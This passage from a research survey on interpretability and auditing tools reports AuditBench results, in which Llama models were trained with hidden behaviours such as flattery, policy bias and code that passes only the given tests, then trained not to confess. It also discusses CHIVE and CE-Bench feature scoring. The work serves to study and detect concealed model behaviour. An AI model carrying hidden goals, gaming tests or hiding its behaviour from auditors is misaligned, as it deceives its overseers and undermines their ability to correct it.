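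Similar tools have done better when researchers planted the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to a model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

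With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The effect of tools that use a model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They taught some models the behaviour with documents describing it and others with conversations demonstrating it. To prevent confessions, they used either good examples alone or good examples with confessions marked as bad.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessions | Average change in success from five internal tools |
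|---|---|---|
| Documents | good examples | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | good examples | about 0 |
| Documents | good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

Tools of this kind clearly helped on only one of the four types of model in *AuditBench*, although Karvonen and colleagues cite it among the studies that found a clear benefit. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type, while activation oracles were among the better internal tools. *AuditBench* did not test natural-language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these autoencoders helped agents investigate another deliberately misaligned model.

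The most successful tools ran many well-chosen inputs and did not use the model's internals, such as its activations. In one, a second language model wrote varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Average results can hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that only generate inputs.

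Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to where the cause appears. A planted behaviour can show up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the conversation. In the secret-word game, for instance, an investigator can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. The natural behaviours in CHIVE usually depend on something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so finding the concept in the activations adds little information. The investigator still needs to know whether it caused the behaviour.

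This explanation fits the weak clues described above, but *AuditBench* and CHIVE differ in their tasks as well as their models. The agent in *AuditBench* must discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the observer in CHIVE knows the behaviour and must predict the effect of an edit. Asking CHIVE's kind of question about models with planted behaviours would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the models.

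The investigating agent can also fail to use relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to write programs that pass only the specific tests it is given instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder detected relevant features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A similar failure could have contributed to the null result in CHIVE, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the clues added almost nothing even when Karvonen and colleagues combined them with the observer's predictions by calculation.

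### Scoring features without predicting behaviour

Some tests of activation tools use pairs of texts without asking anybody to predict a model's output. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. Both stories in a pair concern the same subject but differ in perspective, context or implication. The stories then pass through a language model and a sparse autoencoder. If V₁ and V₂ contain the average activation of every feature on each story, the contrast between them is

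C = |V₁ − V₂|

After rescaling these differences, Gulko and colleagues take the largest one as the contrastive score. A high score means that at least one feature responds very differently to the two stories. An independence score measures how far the most distinctive feature on a pair departs from its average over all the stories. The final score is

contrastive score + independence score − 0.25 × sparsity

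The method takes little compute and gives the same result each time, because no language model has to judge the features. It ranked 77.3% of the pairs of autoencoders compared in the same order as SAEBench, an established benchmark. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement, so agreement could be lower on other autoencoders.

CE-Bench and CHIVE both compare related texts, but they measure different things. A CE-Bench score shows that a feature distinguishes between two stories, not that it affects what the model writes next. The two stories also differ in many ways, so a large difference in activation does not show which property the feature responds to. For example, a feature that is active on a hopeful story and inactive on a bleak one might respond to the mood, the vocabulary or the events. An observer who knows only that the feature separates the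 stories cannot predict what the model would do if only the mood changed.
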